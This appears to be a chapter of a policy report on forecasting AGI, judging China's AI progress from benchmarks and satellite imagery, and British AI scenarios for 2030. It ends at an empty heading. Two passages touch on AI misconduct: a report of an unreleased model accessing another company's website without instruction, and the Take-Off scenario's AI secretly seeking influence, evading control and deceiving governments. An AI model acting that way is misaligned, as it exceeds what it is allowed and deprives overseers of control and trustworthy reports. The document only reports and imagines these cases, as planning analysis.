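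The earliest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It also forecasts that in 2027 an AI company will probably have systems good enough to replace all its human researchers. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

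| Forecasters | When asked | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus users | December 2024 | One system passes conversation, exam, programming and robot tests | 50% by 2031 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th percentile professional across non-physical work at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
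| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for LEAP experts | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Lifland and colleagues set a higher standard of ability than LEAP but expect AI to meet it about two decades sooner, so differences in definition can't explain the gap between the last three rows. The forecasters disagree mainly over whether AI will greatly speed up its own development. LEAP's panel also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn and before METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

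That METR estimate was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its view. In August, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of as much acceleration from AI as METR's estimate implied by November. Lifland and colleagues admit that they published quickly and may have made errors. METR's estimate also depends on which developers it covers, so a planner should hesitate to adopt a 2027 date on this evidence alone.

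On the other hand, the group's earlier work has held up well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered extreme when it came out in April 2025. The scenario was less accurate about politics. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

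### How a defence paper used the dates

In December 2024 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published *Exploring the Future Operating Environment* (Dear, 2024), a paper on what war might look like between 2035 and 2050. Dear took his AGI dates from Metaculus: 2027 for "weak" AGI, before the end of 2029 for a system that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks, and 2032 for one that also surpasses them physically. He concluded that machines would probably lead in all decisions about war, and gave a 40 per cent chance that automation would end countries' dependence on people to create wealth and build up armed forces.

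Dear puts his own probabilities in brackets after many of his claims, which is rare in defence papers. But he describes weak AGI as a system at the 75th percentile of human capabilities, while the Metaculus question only requires a system to reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of a school-leaving exam, pass two language tests and learn an old video game. Someone who read only the paper would expect a far more capable machine in 2027 than the forecasters had in mind.

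Dear then supports these dates with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but gives its 50 per cent date as 2040. The published date was 2047, which fits his own description of it as thirteen years earlier than 2060. The error matters because 2040 falls in the first five years of his period, while 2047 falls near the end. He also treats the survey's definition as equivalent to weak AGI, although it requires machines to outperform people at every task.

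His conclusion may still be right, given how often forecasters have underestimated AI since then. But a ministry that used the paper to decide how many soldiers to recruit in 2040 would be relying on two sources that seem to agree only because of a copying error and a loose definition. The ministry could avoid this by recording the full wording of each question in its plans, next to the probability and date of the forecast.

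Researchers can make similar mistakes with their own surveys. LEAP's panellists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and their average answer was 23 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. If every panellist were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be the same, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error and the institute corrected its report, but Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* and Wladawsky-Berger both give the figure as a probability.

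### Does skill at political questions carry over?

IARPA's forecasters mostly answered questions about events within the next year, in areas where similar events had happened many times. Someone estimating whether a president will lose office can count how often past presidents have lost it. AGI has never happened, so forecasters have no past cases to count and cannot build a track record by forecasting it repeatedly. Tetlock's earlier research on political experts found that their accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

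The 2022 tournament provides some direct evidence that forecasting skill doesn't carry over. The participants who were most accurate on short-term questions held no consistent view about long-term risks, so a government couldn't use their scores to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. Superforecasters' habit of starting from past frequencies may also have made their AI forecasts less accurate, because no machine had been able to do Olympiad mathematics before.

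Combining forecasts can make a shared mistake worse. The formula that turns 70 per cent into 84 per cent would have turned the experts' 8.6 per cent for the Olympiad gold medal into 0.9 per cent. The formula helps when forecasters are cautious for different reasons, but does harm when they all make the same wrong assumption. AI forecasters seem to influence each other or react to the same news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that, among several well-known forecasters, everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, after nearly all the changes in 2025 had been to later dates.

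Supporters of these methods can reply that forecasters learn from their errors. In 2022 the superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Both forecasts may already be out of date, though, because the extrapolation Naam used puts the best model well past eight hours by September 2026.

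Planners can ask forecasters about many smaller steps, as Foretell did, instead of asking about AGI directly, and give more weight to people who get those right. This produces a record within two or three years. Another test of longer forecasts will come in 2030, when more questions from the 2022 tournament close. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and AI experts 9 per cent, though only five AI experts answered.

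### Experts with something to gain

Leaders of AI companies have predicted that human-level AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the median LEAP expert expects. They also need investors to believe that their products will soon be very valuable. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* compares them to cryptocurrency and tobacco executives, whose forecasts about their own industries few people would trust.

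Company leaders' record on AI is better than that comparison suggests. Todd found that they were usually too optimistic, but only a little. If they said something would happen in six months, it generally happened in six to 18 months. They can see unreleased models and know how much computing power they have ordered, so a ministry that ignored them would miss valuable information.

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6 per cent chance under a more exact definition. Redwood credited Anthropic for making a prediction, but wanted it to include earlier milestones that outsiders could check. The Pentagon could require such milestones from every company that sells it AI and publish the scores.

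Other experts also have reasons to favour earlier or later dates. Lifland and colleagues want governments to pause or slow frontier AI, and an early date strengthens their case. An academic who has spent years arguing that language models are a dead end may be slow to move a forecast earlier. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who ignore them. About 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 replied, and its *FAQ* compares this with 4 per cent for another large survey.

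### AI forecasters

A ministry may soon be able to get many of these forecasts from AI. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out luck. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Good Judgment (2026) argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that people and AI together do better than either alone, though the company has an interest in that being true.

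*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that human superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question. With AI, a planning staff could update hundreds of probabilities every morning. But Alexander notes that researchers still have to find out how well AI handles less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if a government chose one policy over another. Planners need those answers most, but the answers are hard to score because a navy that buys new jammers, for example, cannot observe what would have happened if it had waited.

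Like human forecasters, AI systems used for forecasting have no past arrival of AGI to learn from. A ministry that used one to estimate a date for AGI would also be relying on a company's model to predict the progress of that company's next products.

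## Intelligence assessments of rival states' progress

A ministry also needs to know how far a particular rival has got, which the rival may want to hide. On 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sent the US defense secretary a list of questions about China for the Steering Committee. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the full list. He asked how large the gap between US and Chinese AI is, whether the Pentagon can predict Chinese models before their release, how Chinese officials think about AGI, whether anyone would notice if China came close to rapid AI self-improvement, and how well the United States could find secret data centres.

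Banks also suggested that the committee tell intelligence agencies which questions matter most, so that they know what to collect. That would be useful even if the committee's own forecast turned out to be poor, since there is plenty of evidence on some of these questions and almost none on others.

### How large is the gap?

Once a Chinese company releases a model, anyone can test it. The US government's testing centre for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, using nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

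p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the model's chance of solving the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then looks for the US model whose ability is closest to that of the model being tested. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with US models that were two months old. A developer can get such a result without inventing scores, by choosing which tests to report, whereas CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance. V4 scored 97 per cent on one mathematics contest, close to the 100 per cent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 32 per cent against 71 on hacking puzzles.

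Estimates of how many months DeepSeek's V4 lags behind the US frontier depend far more on the choice of tests than on statistical error. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800, give or take 28 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The US frontier had risen by roughly 57 points a month since GPT-5, so the error in V4's score amounts to about half a month of progress. Switching from CAISI's tests to DeepSeek's changes the estimated lag by six months.

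*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern among open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include the best Chinese models. They trailed the best closed models by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train on public test questions, sometimes by accident, which may explain the difference. Epoch AI (2026), using its own index, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026.

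Then, on 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes how it beat the leading American models at building web pages and other software that users see, as judged by people comparing the results. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

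K3 did much worse on other tests. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved about 39 per cent of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models came close to 90 per cent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

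| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 2 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
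| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best closed models | At least 4 months, probably about 6 |

The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when AI improves faster. As Mowshowitz writes, "the months are denser now". If the task horizon doubles every seven months, a country seven months behind has models that can handle tasks half as long as the leader's can. If it doubles every four months, a four-month lag produces the same gap.

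For some military purposes, a rival model's absolute capability matters more than how far it trails the best American models. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that had no active defenders. A command that has to protect weakly defended supply contractors should worry about that result, even though the best American models succeeded six or seven times out of ten.

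Banks also asked about computing power, where the gap is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia. Its main limit is the supply of fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. But Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips smuggled in or rented abroad, so Huawei's output does not cap what they can train.

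### How much does distillation explain?

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason for China's gains, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

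K3's uneven results are some evidence for the official's view. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause of K3's weakness at hacking. American companies try to stop their public models from helping with serious attacks, so a developer copying those models' answers would collect many more good web pages than good exploits. But a company could get the same scores without distillation if it cared more about selling coding tools than about hacking.

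Distillation also leaves the copier a lot of difficult work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. A company needs good engineers and a great many chips to train a model that large.

How much a rival relies on copying matters for a forecast because a country that depends on it will find it hard to overtake the country it copies, and will slow down if it loses access. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that Washington and American companies moved in November 2026 to block distillation, chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. Because they acted against all three together, analysts won't be able to tell from a wider gap in 2027 how much distillation had contributed to China's progress.

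### Can analysts predict the next Chinese model?

Banks wrote that DeepSeek "caught much of our national security community by surprise." He was referring to R1, a reasoning model that the company released on 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed the first such model. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

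Very little about DeepSeek had been secret. Its parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. DeepSeek's V2 model started a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024, and in November the company put a preview of its reasoning model online. In December it published a detailed report on V3, the model R1 was built on, that gave the number of chips used and a cost of about $5.6 million for the final training run. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and many of the people it alarmed in January did not realise this.

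Analysts could therefore have anticipated R1 from public documents. Many seem instead to have watched the large, famous Chinese companies and assumed that export controls would keep a small one from getting near the frontier. Two or three people who read Chinese technical papers every week and could report to someone senior would have helped more than a spy inside DeepSeek.

After R1's release, some forecasts overestimated China's progress. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that China would probably match American models by the end of the year, but that the United States would keep its lead in computing power. In November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it weaker at hacking and software engineering than even older US models such as GPT-5. The prediction about computing power has held up much better.

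The simplest method is to assume a constant lag. With a lag of eight months, an analyst would have expected China's best model in July 2026 to resemble the best American model of November 2025, which was roughly Claude Opus 4.5. But China's K3 ranked above the much newer Opus 4.8 in a general comparison of written answers. The eight-month lag would have been more accurate for mathematics or exploits, so analysts should estimate a separate lag for each ability.

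Evidence available before a release can improve on this rule. Papers show which methods a company has working, though it may not publish its most valuable results. Job advertisements can show that it is moving to a new kind of chip, but not whether the move will succeed. Leaks can be more specific. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses Huawei's systems and his own company's computing power, and checks the claims against technical papers and supply-chain data. Such checks are essential because a speaker may exaggerate to impress investors or officials.

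None of this reveals much about unreleased models, which American officials have trouble assessing even when American companies build them. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) cites an unreleased OpenAI model that accessed the website of another AI company, Hugging Face, without human instruction. It took several days for anyone to identify the model as responsible.

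### How do China's leaders see AGI?

Public intelligence documents describe rival states' AI progress only in general terms. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2026 that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. She did not mention AGI in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026). She was presenting ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which deals mainly with threats in the following year, so it is a poor source of long-term forecasts. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies gave AI far more prominence than in 2024 or 2025 and emphasised how widely China is adopting it.

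In its latest annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon wrote that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap in 2024 and that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) could use such models for cyber operations, decision-making and propaganda (DefenseScoop, *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*, 2025). The judgement was sound but a year old when Congress received it, and on measured trends the task horizon can triple or more in a year.

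Chinese policy documents are hard to interpret on AGI because the language is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is more clearly about spreading AI through the economy, with targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, however, says the company's goal is AGI.

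The public evidence therefore suggests that China's leaders care most about using AI widely and are content to let companies pursue AGI. It is weak evidence about any secret programme, because the government would be unlikely to announce one in an economic plan.

Chinese military writers mostly discuss "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up reconnaissance, command and unmanned weapons. None of this requires AGI. The armed forces' newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, has also carried essays on how AGI might change war. These essays show that officers are thinking about the subject, but they are individual opinions that often draw on American publications, so an American analyst who finds a familiar idea in one may be reading a summary of an American debate. Other Chinese defence scholars complain about poor data and unreliable systems, which suggests that the PLA would have trouble using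 AGI quickly even if a Chinese company built it.

William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that American analysts pay too much attention to language models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025) describes prominent Chinese scientists who doubt that these models alone can reach general intelligence. One is Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing and wants machines that learn causes and values from small amounts of data. Hannas and colleagues conclude that the Chinese state funds several routes to general intelligence, including brain-inspired ones, while American companies have concentrated on language models. In a later paper, they describe Wuhan as a testing ground for AI that learns by operating in a real city.

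If language models stall, a country with other programmes could gain an advantage that nobody had been tracking. But China's most impressive recent results, including R1 and K3, have come from language models. The number of institutes and papers shows how much work is being done but little about whether it is succeeding, and machines such as Darwin Monkey have yet to show general abilities. Scientists who criticise language models may also be competing with language model research for funds. American researchers are working on world models and other alternatives too, though with less state direction. A sensible agency would assign a few analysts to these alternatives and most of the others to language models.

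### Would anyone notice rapid self-improvement?

In a May 2026 letter, Senator Jim Banks's office described AI that outperforms people at AI research as potentially the most meaningful threshold yet proposed, and said America must reach it before China. In June, Banks asked that federal tests of frontier models take this threshold into account, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

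If a Chinese company kept releasing its models, outsiders could see an acceleration in the test scores. Suppose China is L months behind and starts improving at s times the American pace. After t months the lag will be:

L − (s − 1)t

If China were six months behind the United States and progressing twice as fast, it would catch up in six months. An agency that used the same tests each time could detect a two-month narrowing, but only when the next model came out. One good release would also look much like the start of a lasting acceleration. K3, for example, narrowed the gap on several tests, but this could be explained without self-improvement.

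A company that wanted to hide its progress would stop releasing its best models, and analysts would have to rely on indirect signs. The company might move chips from paying customers to research, which would make its public service slower or more expensive. Its leading researchers might stop publishing or travelling. Each sign has an ordinary explanation, such as a chip shortage or a wish to keep methods from competitors, so an agency would get many false alarms.

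METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged widely, even with access to the company's staff and data. An intelligence agency studying a Chinese company from outside would probably miss an acceleration of that size. A well-placed human source or access to the company's internal messages would give it a better chance than any satellite.

### Could China hide a data centre?

Large data centres are much easier to observe than research. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the campus's capacity from commercial satellite images.

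Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the building can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Near-identical buildings in another part of the campus had far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably contained no powerful AI chips.

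Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists signs that the buildings were running: water vapour above the towers, cars parked in front, and coloured smears on the images where fans were turning. Three of the four buildings were in use by August. From Huawei's chip sales and a reported figure for how full the racks were, Epoch AI estimated that the site had computing power equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

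The 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the top is almost four times the bottom. Even the top figure would leave Horinger far behind Colossus 2. The uncertainty would matter much more to an analyst judging whether the site would need three months or a year to train a particular model.

Huawei also wasn't trying to hide Horinger. Officials held a ceremony when work began, and the local government announced that a building had passed inspection. A government that wanted secrecy could put the cooling equipment underground, release the heat into a river, or build beside a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. It could also divide the chips among twenty ordinary-looking sites, though this would make a single large training run slower and harder to manage.

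Analysts can check satellite images against chip counts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and that Horinger held about 11 per cent of them. If analysts could find 70 per cent of the chips, the missing 272,000 would have about two and a half times Horinger's computing power. Most would probably be in ordinary use at companies nobody had checked, but analysts could use the number to set an upper limit on the size of any secret project that used this chip.

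Chips that China uses abroad are a bigger gap in the count. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, estimates that China's cloud access to foreign computing power is equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is twelve times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, and none of this capacity would appear in satellite images of Inner Mongolia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. This may be the cheapest improvement available, because the companies already have much of the information.

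### The missile gap

International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) reports that the House intelligence committee warned of a "failure of imagination" about AI that could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001. DeepSeek's success is a good reason to take the warning seriously, but American agencies have also overestimated rivals' progress.

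The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build if the government made a determined effort. In February 1960 a national intelligence estimate predicted 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, argued for higher numbers, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

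In September 1961, after a year of satellite photographs, the agencies reduced their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. Soviet engineers had built the missile, but it took hours to prepare and needed a huge, exposed launch site. Khrushchev decided to deploy very few and wait for a better design.

An analyst could repeat this error by working out the largest AI model that China's chips could train and assuming that China is training it. China's leaders might prefer to use that computing power to run cheap agents in factories and headquarters. As in 1960, some of the people describing the gap have an interest in how large it looks. An American AI company that wants lighter regulation benefits if China seems close behind, while supporters of export controls would like to show that the controls have held China back. Satellite images eventually settled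 the argument about missiles because launchers are visible from above. Analysts can use such images to count a data centre's cooling towers, but not to see what its models can do.

### Putting uncertainty into words

Intelligence agencies usually express probabilities in words, which readers can easily misunderstand. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office responsible, had meant a probability of about 65 per cent. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all agreed on the wording.

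The United States and Britain now assign numerical ranges to the words their intelligence assessments use to express probability, such as "likely". The American ranges come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the British ones from a "probability yardstick" that the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
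| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. An American analyst would have to call that "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". A minister who read both assessments might think the allies disagreed.

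Analysts also state their confidence in a judgement, which depends on the quality of their evidence. An agency might think a secret Chinese AGI programme unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because it has no sources who would know about one. The American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

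Gabbard's statement shows how unevenly officials apply such language. She said that North Korean hackers "probably" stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and that China "likely" prefers to take Taiwan without a war. But she gave no probability that China would succeed in becoming the global leader in AI by 2030, and did not say how leadership would be judged. The Steering Committee could ask the agencies to add numerical probabilities to their wording, which would take almost no extra work and would let others score the forecasts for accuracy.

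### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

Analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's central assessment office attached numerical probabilities to the forecasts in their reports. David Mandel, a psychologist, and Alan Barnes, who had managed the analysts, checked 1,514 of these forecasts against events and published the results in 2014 as *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*.

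The analysts gave much higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, and their calibration was good. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling the two kinds of event apart. The analysts also seldom hedged, making few forecasts between 40 and 60 per cent.

Their main error was underconfidence. An underconfident analyst might give a 75 per cent chance to events that happen 90 per cent of the time. The problem was worse for harder questions and for those that mattered most to policymakers, perhaps because analysts expect more blame for a confident mistake than for a cautious one. Mandel and Barnes found that they could remove much of the error afterwards by moving the probabilities away from 50 per cent. The Good Judgment Project's formula makes the same kind of adjustment. With *a* = 2, it would turn 75 per cent into 90 per cent.

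An agency shouldn't apply that correction to forecasts about Chinese AI until it has a record of its own forecasts on the subject. The Canadian analysts were mostly forecasting a year ahead or less, about governments and conflicts they had long followed. American analysts were too confident about Soviet missiles in 1960, and moving their probabilities closer to 0 or 100% would have made the estimate worse. An agency could build a record fairly quickly by forecasting, every three months, how the next Chinese models will score on CAISI's unpublished tests and how many buildings at Horinger will be running.

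## Scenarios and tabletop exercises

A government with a forecast of how well the next Chinese models will perform still has to decide what to do about them. Scenarios let officials test a plan against several futures, and tabletop exercises make them take decisions in one of them. Researchers and officials in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands have written scenarios for advanced AI since 2023, and American researchers have built exercises around AGI.

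### How to build a set of scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains the usual method step by step. The office, which advises the British government, first wrote AI scenarios in 2023. It replaced them in June 2026, working with the AI Security Institute and the government's technology department.

Analysts begin by looking for critical uncertainties, factors that will strongly affect the outcome but could go either way. In 2023 they chose five: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each factor, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2^5, or 32, possible futures.

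Some of these futures make no sense. AI that can barely finish an office task, for example, is unlikely to put most office workers out of a job. The analysts compared every pair of outcomes, discarded the incoherent combinations and kept 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the analysts wrote each one as a story.

The experts weren't voting for the most likely futures, so a reader can't treat the five scenarios as equally probable or assume they cover every important possibility.

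### Britain's five futures for 2030

For the 2026 set, the analysts made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty because AI could spread widely without replacing many workers. They scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. The scores compare plausible outcomes for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI that is substantially better than in mid-2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
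|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The five scenarios follow three trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, AI speeds up its own development and outperforms experts at virtually everything.

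AGI exists by 2030 in three of the five scenarios, by the usual definition, which the Government Office for Science also uses. The analysts chose the scenarios for contrast and did not assess how likely each one was, so this doesn't mean AGI has a 60 per cent chance of existing by 2030.

The Government Office for Science's middle trajectory, in which AI completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer, looks cautious for software. If METR's task horizon keeps doubling every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026, it will pass a working month in spring 2028. But the Office warns against simply extending METR's data, and the middle trajectory may be a better guide to messier jobs.

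Six factors with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations, so any set of five scenarios leaves gaps. None of the five has AI reaching the highest capability while staying under human control, so a ministry worried about a rival with reliable superhuman AI would have to write that scenario itself. None combines highly capable AI with slow adoption either, though the office acknowledges that this could happen.

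### Military competition in the five scenarios

The Ministry of Defence took part in the workshops for the 2026 scenarios. Each scenario has a short section on global cooperation that covers military competition.

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI is central to military operations, especially drone warfare, but people still supervise most uses. States often use AI to launch cyberattacks, but good defences keep them from escalating. The larger worry is that China, with its strength in energy and manufacturing, might overtake the United States while AI progress is slow.

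The Open Frontier scenario has the same level of AI but is much more dangerous. Models that anyone can download are almost as good as the best ones, and states and criminals use them to automate cyber campaigns lasting weeks. AI shortens many steps in surveillance and target selection from hours to seconds, while conflict in East Asia reduces the supply of chips. Planners who assume that slower AI progress will bring a quieter decade could learn a lot from comparing these two scenarios.

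In the Augmented Growth scenario, serious accidents have pushed allies to agree on safety standards and on human control of most military AI. But they can't confirm that other countries comply, and they increasingly suspect that some are cheating.

Transformation Economy is mostly about dependence on two American companies that supply most users with AI. Allied countries need this AI for defence as well as business, and their access sometimes depends on political alignment. Britain also collects less income tax and spends more on welfare because AI has replaced so many workers. This would leave less money for its armed forces.

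In the Take-Off scenario, the American government and leading companies jointly control the best AI and give Britain and other close intelligence allies limited access several months later. China is close behind, and even a small lead in AI could allow one side to use cyberwarfare to leave its opponent "blind and defenceless". Rival states are developing drone swarms that fight without human intervention. The leading AI system is secretly working to gain influence and avoid human control, and officials dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing the race.

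To stress-test a plan, officials ask how it would work in each scenario. Suppose the Ministry of Defence wants to run much of its headquarters work on an American frontier model. The plan works well in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth. In Transformation Economy, a diplomatic quarrel could cut off the service. In Take-Off, British commanders would get each model months after the Americans, and the model might be deceiving both countries. The ministry could still go ahead, but it would know to keep a second model on its own computers and enough trained staff to work without either model.

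The scenarios are too general to test a plan for a particular brigade or ship, so departments have to add their own detail. The health department did this by assuming that AI would be highly capable and studying only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This was reasonable for hospitals, but a defence ministry that made the same choice would leave out Open Frontier, in which cyberattacks by states and criminals last for weeks.

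### The 2023 scenarios and what happened next

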